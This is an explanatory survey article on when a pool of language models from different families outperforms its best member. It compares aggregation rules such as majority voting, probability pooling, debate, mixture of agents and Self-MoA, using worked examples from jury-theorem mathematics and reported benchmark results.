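# Combining different language models: when a mixed pool beats its best member, and which rule should combine the answers

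## What it means to combine several language models

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). When someone types a question, the model continues the text with an answer. Many companies now offer such models, so anyone can put the same question to several of them and combine their answers. The combined answers are sometimes more accurate than those of the best single model and sometimes less accurate. Researchers disagree about why, and about which way of combining answers works best.

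### Why one model can give two answers

*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) explains that the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary at each step. The software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, while higher temperatures flatten the distribution, so the software draws less likely tokens more often. A different token early on can change the rest of the answer.

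In practice, answers can vary even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this mainly to server load. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers, which slightly changes the results.

*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a model's answers vary by asking each model every question of a four-option general-knowledge test ten times. At temperature 0.7, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) made the same choice at least nine times out of ten on 62% of the questions, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama did so on 96%. However, the larger model consistently gave the same wrong answer on 17% of the questions. Asking a different model might help with those questions,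 while asking the same one again would not.

### What a model family is

A model family is a set of models from one developer that share much of their training data and design, such as Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama or Anthropic's Claude. Different families also have much in common. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out that these families all use the same basic design, the Transformer, learn by predicting the next token, and train on heavily overlapping data, which often includes sources such as Wikipedia and the web archive Common Crawl.

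Language models differ because each developer makes its own choices. *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lists differences in architecture, size, method of splitting text into tokens, training data and training method. Developers add further differences when they tune the trained model using people's judgements of its answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback). *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) notes that each of the twelve models it compares uses its own version of this procedure.

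These choices affect how a model writes. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of five chat models had written a text, and it was right 97.1% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Among four sizes of Qwen2.5, a single model family, accuracy was 59.8%, against 25% for guessing. This is evidence about style more than knowledge, since shuffling the words of each text barely lowered the classifier's accuracy. Two models can phrase an answer differently and still be wrong about the same fact, and Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that models' errors coincide more often than they would by chance.

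An agent is one language model answering a question, either alone or given other agents' answers. A mixed pool ("heterogeneous" in many papers) is a set of agents from different model families, and a single-model pool ("homogeneous") consists of copies of one model. Models are mixed in the hope that their knowledge is complementary, meaning that one model is right on questions that another gets wrong.

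### Three kinds of aggregation rule

An aggregation rule turns the agents' outputs into one answer. It can work on their final answers, their probabilities or their text.

Voting combines models' answers. A majority vote takes one answer from each agent and returns the most common one, even if it has less than half of the votes. A repeated-sample vote takes several sampled answers from each model and counts them together; with only one model, this is called self-consistency. A weighted vote gives some agents' answers more weight, for instance because those agents have been more accurate in the past. All of these votes need answers that a program can match against each other, so *MoCo* (Feng, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a software library of 26 ways to combine models, restricts voting to tasks with a definite answer.

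A model's posterior is the probability it assigns to each possible answer based on all its information. A linear pool averages the models' posteriors. The product rule multiplies them and rescales the products to sum to one. The result is an estimate of the pooled posterior, which is the probability of each answer given all the models' information combined.

Suppose that on a yes-or-no question one model puts 90% on "yes" while two others each put 60% on "no". A majority vote returns "no". A linear pool, which averages the probabilities, returns "yes", because the average for "yes" is (90 + 40 + 40) / 3, or about 57%. Which result to prefer depends on whether the first model is well calibrated, meaning that answers it gives 90% probability are right about 90% of the time.

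The remaining rules work on text. In a debate, agents read one another's answers and revise their own over one or more rounds before a final answer is taken. In a mixture of agents, several models propose answers and another model uses them to write a new one. These rules can handle essays as easily as sums, but *When One LLM Drools, Multi-LLM Collaboration Rules* (2025) warns that errors in one model's output can spread to the others.

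Routing and merging are related techniques that do not combine models' outputs. Routing picks one model for each question, and merging does arithmetic on the models' parameters, which often requires the models to share an architecture.

### The best member, the vote and the oracle

Three numbers describe how a pool performs on a test. The first is the accuracy of its best member, the model that scores highest when answering alone. The second is the accuracy of the aggregation rule, here a majority vote. The third is oracle accuracy, the share of questions that at least one model gets right. A selector would reach this score if it always picked a right answer whenever any model gave one. The all-wrong rate, β, is the share of questions that every model gets wrong, so oracle accuracy equals 1 − β.

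The table shows three invented models on six invented multiple-choice questions, with right answers in bold.

| Question | Key | Model X | Model Y | Model Z | Majority vote | At least one right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | **A** | **A** | **A** | **A** | yes |
| 2 | C | **C** | **C** | B | **C** | yes |
| 3 | B | **B** | D | **B** | **B** | yes |
| 4 | D | **D** | A | A | A | yes |
| 5 | A | C | **A** | C | C | yes |
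| 6 | B | C | C | D | C | no |
| Right | | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

Model X is the best member, with 67% accuracy. The vote scores 50%, because on question 4 the two weaker models give the same wrong answer and outvote X. Oracle accuracy is 83%, and β is 17%.

If two cells change so that Y is right on question 4 and Z is right on question 5, the best score of any single model is still 4 of 6 and oracle accuracy is still 5 of 6, but the vote rises to 5 of 6. The vote previously scored below the best member, and now it matches the highest score that any choice among the agents' answers could reach. The difference is in how the right answers are spread over the questions.

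Real pools can look like the first version of the table. On a benchmark of Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the best model scored 90.5% and a majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, although at least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of the questions. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper concludes that no rule working without an answer key could recover the correct answers that the vote missed. The failure of a majority vote is weak evidence for such a broad claim, because weighted votes and pooling use information that a majority vote ignores.

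### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for voting is much older than computers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* credits the first such theorem to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, in 1785. It concerns an odd number of voters choosing between two options, one of them correct, and it has two main conditions:

- each voter is better than chance, meaning right with a probability p above one half;
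- the voters' errors are independent, so that one voter's mistake does not make another's more likely.

If both conditions hold, a majority vote of three or more voters is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) adds that the original version assumes all voters are equally competent.

If three independent models are each right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441, multiplying by 3 because any of the three models can be the wrong one. The majority is right in both cases, so its accuracy is 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4%. With five such models, the majority is right 83.7% of the time.

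Adding two voters at a time shows why accuracy climbs. The newcomers can change the outcome only if the existing majority leads by a single vote and both of them vote against it. If each voter is right with probability p, the newcomers correct a wrong majority p times for every 1 − p times they overturn a right one. At 70%, they correct seven wrong majorities for every three right ones they overturn. When p is below one half, they overturn more right majorities than they correct wrong ones, so accuracy falls. Three independent voters who are each right 40% of the time produce a majority that is right only 35.2% of the time.

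If the three models are copies that always agree, the majority vote's accuracy stays at 70%. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) shows mathematically that, in a pool of any size, the gain from combining models disappears as their correlation becomes perfect. Repeated samples from one model usually fall between these extremes, because only some of its answers change much from draw to draw.

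Partial overlap in errors also limits the gain. Suppose all three models fail together on one question in five and err independently on the rest, where each is right 87.5% of the time. Each model still scores 70% overall, but the vote now reaches 76.6%, and adding more models of this kind cannot lift it above 80%. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) finds the same pattern in a more general statistical model, where shared errors leave a failure rate that a larger committee cannot remove.

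With more than two options, the first condition changes. Among many independent agents, the right answer wins if each agent is more likely to choose it than any other option. A 40% chance is enough if no wrong option reaches 40%. If the agents are more likely to choose a particular wrong option than the right one, adding agents makes the wrong result more certain.

### What a fair comparison needs

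The first comparison to make is between the combined answer and the pool's best member, because a combination can match the average member and still do worse than the best. In the table above, the vote equals the average of the three models but loses to X. Identifying the best member takes questions with known answers. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, identifies it on the same questions used for the test, which slightly inflates the single model's score and makes the reported room for improvement conservative.

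A pool of five models also produces five answers, and having more answers can help even when they all come from one model. The second comparison is therefore between the pool and the same number of samples from one model. Chen takes the same number of separate samples from each side. Feng and colleagues keep the pool at eight agents and vary the mix, from one model used eight times to eight different models used once each, so any change in the result comes from the mix rather than the number of agents.

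The third comparison is at equal token use, because systems with the same number of agents can use very different numbers of tokens. If five agents each write an answer and revise it twice after reading the other four, they write fifteen answers and read forty. A majority vote needs five answers and no reading. *From Talking Words to Sharing Thoughts* (2026) reports that a method combining probabilities used over 97% fewer tokens than text-based systems, with accuracy at least as good. *Multi-agent decision making* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) draws the same number of responses from each agent and also reports total token use, finding that debate uses many more tokens than voting.

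Small differences also need repeated runs to confirm. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran each system ten times on multi-step tasks and found gaps of 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst run. Scores on long multiple-choice tests are steadier. In Pinhanez and colleagues' experiment, the 8-billion-parameter Llama's total score had a standard deviation of only 0.4 points, even though many of its individual answers changed.

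### The kinds of test

Most of the evidence comes from three kinds of test:

- A multiple-choice test offers fixed options, and a program compares the chosen letter with the key.
- An open-ended mathematics test offers no options, and a program compares the final number or expression with a reference answer.
- A coding test asks for a program and runs it on a set of test cases. Two correct programs rarely match word for word, so a plain vote has little to count.

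Errors in automatic grading can be larger than the effects under study. Chen's first grading program looked for the first letter in each response and misjudged one wordy model's accuracy by 26 percentage points. Chen then regraded every answer.

Accuracy also depends on the question format. Chen tested the same models on the same 79 graduate-level science questions with and without answer options, and removing the options lowered average accuracy from 66% to 51%. Lucky guesses may explain part of that gap, since a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time. Luck inflates oracle accuracy even more. If fifteen models guessed blindly and independently on four-option questions, they would all miss a given question only 1.3% of the time, so the pool's oracle accuracy would be 98.7%.

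## The case for mixing model families

Models trained on different data learn different things, so a mixed pool can hold evidence that no single member has. Anyone who had all of that evidence and weighed it correctly would, on average, answer at least as well as the best member. Even a weaker model can contribute, because it may have learned something that a stronger one missed.

### How to measure complementary knowledge

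A simple measure of complementary knowledge is the chance that model B is right given that model A is wrong, or P(B right | A wrong). Suppose A answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and B is right on 8 of the 20 that A misses. The measure is then 8/20, or 40%, and the pair's oracle accuracy is

P(A right) + P(A wrong) × P(B right | A wrong) = 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 88%.

This formula does not include B's overall accuracy, so a model that scores 60% overall but is right on 8 of A's 20 misses adds more than one that scores 78% but is right on only 2 of them.

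We can measure a second sample from A the same way, by how often it is right when the first was wrong. Mixing is better if B is right more often in those cases than the second sample. A new sample rarely helps when A keeps giving the same wrong answer, as the larger Llama model in Pinhanez and colleagues' study did on some questions.

A high value helps only if the aggregation rule picks the right answer when the two models disagree, and giving each model one vote makes every disagreement a tie.

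*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) tested whether models differ by more than sampling noise, and found that eight models agreed with one another less often than each agreed with itself over repeated samples. On two collections of open-ended conversations, a pool of 32 models behaved like about 20 independent ones. Such conversations have no answer key, so this result is evidence of variety more than of knowledge. *The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) studied 21 models on 16 benchmarks that do have answer keys, and found that different models get different questions right, according to their specializations.

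### Mixture of agents

*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system built on this idea, which arranges models in layers. In the first layer, several models, called proposers, answer the question independently. Each model in the next layer reads all of those answers and writes its own. Finally, a single model, the aggregator, reads the latest answers and writes the final one. Its prompt includes a warning that some of the answers may be wrong and an instruction not to simply copy them.

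The main version used six open models in three layers, with Qwen1.5-110B as the final aggregator. The test was AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions representing real use. A judge based on GPT-4 compares each response with one from an earlier GPT-4 model, and the score is the share of comparisons won, adjusted for response length. The mixture scored 65.1%, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o, the previous leader, and 51.3% for WizardLM, the best of the six members.

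In one example, a user wanted to talk about the song "Smooth". One model's answer described its mix of rock, pop and Latin music, another identified it as a collaboration between Rob Thomas and Santana, and WizardLM's mentioned its twelve weeks at the top of the American chart. The aggregator combined all three points in its final answer, but the judge scored that answer no higher than WizardLM's alone.

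Wang and colleagues also compared several models with several samples from one model, using two layers and the same aggregator. Six different models scored 61.3%, against 56.7% for six samples from one model. The mixed models also led by 1.9 points with three proposals and by 4.3 points with two.

Another experiment in the same paper, which used each model in turn as the only proposer, weakens that result. Qwen1.5-110B scored 56.7%, which suggests that it was the single model in the first comparison. WizardLM scored 63.8%, more than the six-model mix. Mixing therefore beat repeated samples from one member but apparently not from the best one. Self-MoA, a later method, samples only the best model. Another limitation is that AlpacaEval measures which response a judge prefers rather than whether it is correct.

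### Debate among copies and among different models

Evidence on tasks with right answers comes from Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, a paper later retitled *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*. It tested five debate methods:

- Society of Minds, the simplest, is a plain debate that ends in a majority vote.
- Multi-Persona has an "angel" and a "devil" argue before a judge.
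- Exchange-of-Thought gives the agents different roles and takes their confidence into account.
- ChatEval also assigns roles and varies how the agents communicate.
- AgentVerse chooses roles for each task and has a verifier decide how the discussion continues.

The authors ran each method on nine benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics and programming, with four models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two sizes of Llama 3.1. That makes 36 settings per method, and in each one all the agents were copies of the same model. The baseline was one model answering alone after the instruction "Let's think step by step".

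None of the five methods significantly beat this baseline in more than 20% of the settings, and Multi-Persona never did. Voting over repeated samples usually did better still. With GPT-4o-mini on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, the vote scored 82.1% and step-by-step prompting 80.7%, while the debate methods scored between 67.9% and 80.4%. Adding agents or rounds rarely changed the outcome. However, with GPT-4o-mini, debate beat a single model without the step-by-step instruction in 34 of 45 comparisons, which helps explain why earlier papers reported gains.

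To find out why debate did so poorly, Zhang and colleagues counted the answers each method changed. Multi-Persona, ChatEval and AgentVerse corrected many wrong answers but also replaced many right ones. Society of Minds and Exchange-of-Thought made fewer changes of both kinds. The researchers suspected that copies of one model lacked the varied knowledge that makes human discussion useful.

Their remedy is to pick the model at random each time an agent writes a response, with equal chances for GPT-4o-mini and the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The prompts and the debate procedure stay the same. The researchers applied this to every method except Multi-Persona. The table gives average accuracy over the nine benchmarks.

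| Debate method | GPT-4o-mini only | Llama only | Mixed | Mixed against the two models' average | Mixed against the better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society of Minds | 74.3% | 69.9% | 76.7% | +6.4% | +2.4 points |
| Exchange-of-Thought | 73.4% | 66.5% | 75.7% | +8.2% | +2.3 points |
| ChatEval | 74.8% | 69.6% | 75.1% | +4.0% | +0.3 points |
| AgentVerse | 75.7% | 68.4% | 74.0% | +2.7% | −1.7 points |

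The published gains, in the fifth column, are relative increases over the average of the two single-model debates. Against the better of the two, shown in the last column, the gains are much smaller, and AgentVerse loses accuracy.

A debate should also beat its best member answering alone. GPT-4o-mini with step-by-step prompting averages 77.0% over the same nine benchmarks, slightly more than the best mixed debate. The two programming tests account for the deficit. On the other seven, mixed Society of Minds averages 80.0%, against 79.0% for step-by-step prompting and 80.4% for a repeated-sample vote with GPT-4o-mini alone. However, the Society of Minds agents were not told to reason step by step, and Zhang and colleagues found that adding this instruction improved mixed debates further.

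The paper's best evidence for complementary knowledge comes from sorting the questions by which model's own debate had solved them. Most of the improvement came from questions that only one of the two had solved. The mixed debate often got these right, so the second model was supplying useful answers, although the procedure lost some of them. When both models had failed, the mixed debate usually failed too.

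### Votes over mixed teams of small models

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, separated the effect of mixing from that of debating. They chose small models because these still make enough mistakes on standard tests to leave room for improvement. Their 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download, range from 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters and come from eleven vendor families, including Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Phi, Granite, Olmo and Nemotron. The tests consisted of 100 questions each on arithmetic, school word problems, general knowledge and common sense, plus biographies of 40 computer scientists.

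Models with at least 85% accuracy when answering alone were classed as strong, those below 60% as weak, and the rest as middle. Nineteen of the models were then combined into 80 three-model teams covering every combination of tiers, and no team had two models of the same vendor and generation.

Each team then answered every question by debate and by vote, producing nine responses each time. In the debate, each of the three models answered and then revised its answer twice. In the vote, each model gave three independent answers, and the most common answer became the team's answer. The vote averaged 89.4% over the four automatically scored tests and the debate 88.4%. A repeat with different questions gave almost the same gap.

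In 19 cases, each a team on one of the knowledge tests, a debate among weak or middle-tier models beat the best member's solo accuracy by at least 10 points. In those cases the debate gained 13.5 points on average and the plain vote 16.4. The authors recommend pooling votes from different small models, which they say lifts weak deployments 10 to 20 points above their best member without debate.

That range comes only from the 19 cases with large gains, so it describes the successes better than the typical team. The comparison also gives the team nine responses and its best member only one, and nine samples from a single weak model can produce gains just as large. On the commonsense test, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 rose from 26% with one answer to 69% with a vote over nine, and Mistral 7B rose from 49% to 73%. Some of that rise probably comes from unreadable answers, which the scoring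 program marks as wrong. Llama 3.2's single answers scored 17% on the four-option general-knowledge test, below the 25% expected from guessing.

Team accuracy also depended heavily on the members' strength. The vote scored 93.2% with three strong models, 88.2% with three from the middle tier and 76.7% with three weak ones. Ferreira and colleagues found no benefit from spanning more families once they accounted for the members' strength. Their results support taking a vote across a mixed team when only weak models are available, but don't establish how much of the gain comes from the mix and how much from having nine answers.

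### Why personas do not add knowledge

An easier way to make agents differ is to give copies of one model different personas, such as a meticulous analyst or a Roman jurist. A persona changes the model's instructions but not its parameters, which store what the model learned in training. The persona may help the model use that information, but it cannot supply a missing fact unless the instructions contain it. A model from another family was trained differently, so its parameters may contain the missing fact.

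Ferreira and colleagues tested this with 50 unconventional personas, including a pirate captain and a Zen master who speaks in riddles. For each model, they built eleven teams of three personas, ranging from nearly identical to as different as possible, based on how the model internally represented the persona descriptions. They compared debates among these teams with debates that used no personas.

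Three nearly identical personas lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on word problems, 4.2 on general knowledge and 7.3 on commonsense questions. The most varied personas recovered part of the loss but still scored below ordinary debate on all three tests. On commonsense questions, they reached 73.9%, compared with 78.3% for ordinary debate. More varied personas also did not make the agents' first answers disagree more.

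The authors suggest that playing a role takes up capacity that a small model needs for the task. The loss was smaller for stronger models. With Llama 4 Scout, the largest model in the study, the most varied persona teams beat a vote over repeated samples on both knowledge tests. Personas may do less harm in larger models, and a well-chosen one might bring out knowledge that a plain prompt misses, but neither effect would give the pool any evidence that the model lacks.

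Fine-tuning is different because it changes a model's parameters by continuing its training on new examples. Two versions of one model can then encode different knowledge, even though they share most of their training.

### Pools of leading models

Leading models have different strengths, even though they have learned much of the same material. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that no single model led on every kind of task in August 2026. Across fourteen benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 97.6% of the best score on each. Choosing the better of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 for each benchmark matched the best score on all fourteen. That choice requires knowing the scores in advance, and it is routing between models rather than combining their answers.

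The largest reported gains come from Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026). Its Fugu-Ultra system is a language model trained to divide a task among other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. It writes a plan of up to five steps, assigns each step to one model and selects which earlier results that model receives. Fugu-Ultra scored higher than all three models on seven of eleven benchmarks, tied with the best on one and fell below the best on three. The table gives some of the scores.

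| Benchmark | Fugu-Ultra | Best of the three models |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 73.7% | 69.2% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 82.1% | 78.2% (GPT-5.5) |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 95.5% | 94.3% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (many disciplines) | 50.0% | 49.8% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| MRCRv2 (finding details in long texts) | 93.6% | 94.8% (GPT-5.5) |

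On the science test, the system relied mainly on Gemini and used GPT-5.5 for calculations, which fits the idea that the models have complementary knowledge. However, most of the single-model scores come from the models' developers, and the comparison is between one attempt by a single model and a plan that may use several attempts. A pool of three copies of the best model, managed in the same way, might also have improved on that model's single attempt.

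Sakana AI ran one comparison under more equal conditions. Each system did 123 experiments to try to improve the training program of a small language model, with the same tools and computing budget per experiment. Fugu-Ultra reached an average error of 0.9774 over three runs, and the best single model reached 0.9781. The difference is smaller than the variation between runs.

*Collective Intelligence with Foundation Models* (2026) also reports that a mixed pool of three models, with added stages of criticism and synthesis, outscored every member, including the strongest, Hermes-4-405B. The members worked without those stages, so here too the gain may come from the stages rather than the mixing.

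Forecasting allows a cleaner comparison, because each model gives a probability and these can simply be averaged. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) used 113 yes-or-no questions from a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. They pooled Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that they had fine-tuned for forecasting. They tried all 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among these models with at most three from any one.

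The best team took two forecasts from the fine-tuned model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. On a scale where a constant 50% forecast earns 0 and perfect forecasts earn 100, the best team without Grok scored about 1.7 points lower. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1 points. Grok ranked third when forecasting alone, but its forecasts differed more from the other models' forecasts, while Gemini and GPT-5 could largely replace each other.

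Aitchison and colleagues explain this with an identity from 1994. The squared error of an averaged forecast equals the members' average squared error minus their average squared distance from the averaged forecast. Suppose two models give an event probabilities of 90% and 50%, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. Each forecast is 0.2 away from the averaged forecast of 70%, so the average squared distance is 0.04, and the averaged forecast's squared error is 0.13 − 0.04 = 0.09. When members disagree, the averaged forecast always has a lower squared error than the members do on average, but it can still do worse than the best member, whose error here was 0.01.

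The winning team was chosen on the same questions used to score it, and the paper reports no confidence intervals. Each team combined five forecasts, with at most three from any one model, so no team used a single model. A separate test with adjustable weights did include single models. In that test, mixing GPT-5 and Gemini gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two, while adding the fine-tuned model gained about 2.7 points.

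Plain votes among recent models produce smaller gains. *BioEVAL* (2026) searched for the best five-model team on 359 bioengineering questions. The winning team, which included a Qwen model with only 0.8 billion parameters, scored 92.5%, against 90.0% for the best single model, a gain of about nine right answers. On medical questions, *From Small to Large* (2026) found that the best of the 495 possible four-model teams scored 89.4%, against 88.3% for the best single model, at 3.1 times the cost. A vote of all twelve models scored 88.0%. Both searches chose the winning team after seeing the answers, so they show that a better team existed, but not that anyone could have picked it in advance.

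Picking the most accurate models may not work well. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) found that the strongest models often made the most similar predictions, and that a slightly weaker but different model could be right where they were wrong. But Chen found that a mixed pool beat repeated samples from one model when its members were of similar quality, and otherwise rarely beat its best member.

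## The case for sampling the best model repeatedly

Adding a model to a pool adds its mistakes as well as its knowledge. If the new model is weaker than the best member, the average quality of the answers falls, and the extra mistakes may outweigh the extra knowledge. The alternative is to take the same number of answers from the best member alone. Those answers vary less, but they all come from the strongest model available. People who favour this approach accept that variety helps, but they argue that quality matters more and that mixing models usually increases variety while lowering quality.

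### How weaker models outvote a stronger one

Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions with independent errors. One is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%. A majority vote is right in three cases:

- all three models are right: 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.324;
- the best model and exactly one of the others are right: 2 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432;
- the best model is wrong and both of the others are right: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036.

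The total is 79.2%, almost 11 points below the best member alone. Condorcet's theorem does not rule this out, because these voters are not equally competent.

The vote differs from the best model only when the two weaker models agree against it. If the best model is 90% accurate and the weaker models are each 60% accurate, both weaker models are wrong while the best is right on 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 14.4% of questions. They are both right while it is wrong on 3.6%, so they overturn four right answers for every wrong one they correct. The vote matches the best model's accuracy when the best model's odds of being right equal the square of each weaker model's odds. At 90% accuracy the odds are 9 to 1, so each weaker model needs odds of 3 to 1, or 75% accuracy.

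Three samples from the 90% model avoid this problem. Their majority vote would score 90% if they always agreed and 97.2% if their errors were independent. In practice, the score usually falls in between.

Ali (2026), in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, derives a related constraint that holds for any two models, independent or not. Let d be the share of questions that only the better model gets right, and r the share that only the weaker one gets right. Questions that both get right add equally to both accuracies, so the gap in accuracy equals d − r. In the example, the better model alone is right on 36% of questions and a weaker model alone on 6%, so the gap is 30 points. With that gap, however different the two models are, the share of questions on which the weaker one can do harm is 30 percentage points larger than the share on which it can help.

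Real votes show the same imbalance. In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Kim (2026) compared the vote of every possible three-model team with that team's best member on three tests.

| Test | Models | Three-model teams | Teams whose vote beat the best member | Average gain over the best member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 30 | 4,060 | 9.95% | −3.7 points |
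| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 22 | 1,540 | 4.68% | −2.7 points |
| MuSiQue (multi-step questions about documents) | 20 | 1,140 | 0.61% | −7.1 points |

In every team, at least one partner correctly answered a question that the best member missed, so the models had some complementary knowledge. But cases where the best member was right and both partners were wrong were about three to four times as common as the reverse.

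Kim's rule somewhat understates voting's accuracy because it counts a question as correct only if at least two of the three models are right. If the best member is right and its partners give two different wrong answers, a vote that settles ties in favour of the best member would also be right. Kim also identified each team's best member on the same questions used for scoring. When Kim used a random half of the questions to pick the best member and the other half for scoring, the share of winning votes rose to 16.2%, 12.8% and 3.4%, still a small minority.

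Voting in larger teams can also be less accurate than using the best member alone. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), the members of one set of five-model teams averaged 65.4% accuracy across ten benchmarks, compared with 76.8% for the teams' votes and 84.4% for their best members. In medicine, *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) also found that three-model votes beat the average model but did not consistently beat their best member.

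### Self-MoA: six samples from one model

*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested repeated sampling within a mixture of agents, where one model writes the final answer from several proposals. Its method, Self-MoA, keeps the same prompt but samples every proposal from the best model at temperature 0.7.

Li and colleagues began with the six models and the AlpacaEval 2.0 test that Wang and colleagues had used. Alone, WizardLM won 53.1% of comparisons, while the six models averaged 37.3% and the weakest won 25.4%. With Qwen1.5-110B as the aggregator, six samples from WizardLM (Self-MoA) scored 65.7%, and one answer from each of the six models scored 59.1%. Wang and colleagues had reported 61.3% for a two-layer mix of six models, which would narrow the gap from 6.6 points to 4.4. Li and colleagues put the original three-layer mixture at 65.4%, about level with Self-MoA,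 but it needs 13 model calls per question instead of 7.

Self-MoA's lead was much smaller on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations scored out of ten. It scored 9.13 against 9.06, and 9.52 against 9.39 with GPT-4o as the aggregator.

Both of those tests rely on a judge's preferences, so Li and colleagues also used three benchmarks with right answers. These were MMLU, CRUX (predicting the input or output of short Python functions) and MATH (competition math problems). They chose three small models, each the best of the three on one benchmark: Qwen2-7B for MMLU, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite for CRUX and Qwen2-Math-7B for MATH. They tried 13 ways of dividing six proposals among these models, always with Qwen2-7B as the aggregator.

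| Benchmark | Best model, one answer | Best of the 13 mixtures | Six samples from the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 66.2% | 68.9% | 69.0% |
| CRUX | 49.5% | 47.0% | 50.8% |
| MATH | 69.6% | 67.6% | 68.4% |

Self-MoA beat every mixture on every benchmark, though its lead over the closest mixture on MMLU was only 0.1 points. On CRUX and MATH, no mixture matched a single answer from the specialist. Self-MoA also fell short of that single answer on MATH, where the aggregator was much weaker at mathematics than the specialist. When the specialist also aggregated the answers, the score rose to 69.8%.

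### How much quality counts against variety

To measure the trade-off, Li and colleagues varied both the mix of models and the temperature, which gave them about 70 sets of proposals per benchmark. Quality, q, is the average accuracy of the six proposers. Variety, d, is the Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different answers the six proposals contain. It equals 1 if they are identical and 6 if they have nothing in common. For each benchmark they fitted the equation

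accuracy of the final answer = α × q + β × d + γ

after rescaling q and d into standard deviations, so that α and β can be compared. The constant γ sets the overall level.

| Benchmark | Quality (α) | Variety (β) | Variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2.56 | 1.84 | 0.77 |
| CRUX | 4.55 | 1.42 | 0.69 |
| MATH | 4.72 | 2.84 | 0.76 |

On CRUX, an increase of one standard deviation in quality is associated with a gain of about 4.5 points, and the same increase in variety with a gain of 1.4 points. A pool that loses one standard deviation of quality therefore needs 3.2 standard deviations more variety to make up for it, compared with only 1.4 standard deviations on MMLU.

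Both coefficients are positive on all three benchmarks, so more variety at the same quality does help. Their relative size also depends on the models in the experiment. Accuracy on CRUX ranged from 28% to 50% among the three specialists, so quality could explain much of the difference in performance between mixtures. If the models were about equally accurate, quality would hardly vary, and differences in performance would have to come from something else. The Vendi score is also an imperfect measure of complementary knowledge, because it measures how much the answers differ, and a higher temperature can make answers differ without adding any knowledge.

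When Li and colleagues gave stronger proposers more weight in q, instead of averaging all proposers equally, the equation fitted better on MMLU (R² rose from 0.77 to 0.88) and CRUX (0.69 to 0.75), but slightly worse on MATH. This suggests that an aggregator can partly ignore weak proposals when it knows the subject well enough to recognise them.

Some measures of variety mostly reflect how weak the models are. Kim examined one that counts how often two models are not both right. Its correlation with the models' average error rate was between 0.97 and 0.99 on the three tests, largely because weaker models are less often right together. Choosing a pool to maximise this measure would therefore mainly select bad models.

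### Where mixing won in the same paper

Self-MoA used a different model for each benchmark. Choosing the best model this way requires knowing in advance what kind of question will be asked and having questions of that kind with known answers to test the models on.

Li and colleagues removed this advantage by combining the three benchmarks into one task and hiding which benchmark each question came from. Self-MoA then had to use one model throughout. Six samples from DeepSeek-Coder, the best model on average, scored 59.69%. Two of the 13 mixtures did better. Three proposals each from DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2-Math scored 60.04%, and a four-to-two split scored 59.86%. The lead of 0.35 points grows to 0.71 when the average is weighted so that CRUX, where scores vary most, doesn't dominate it.

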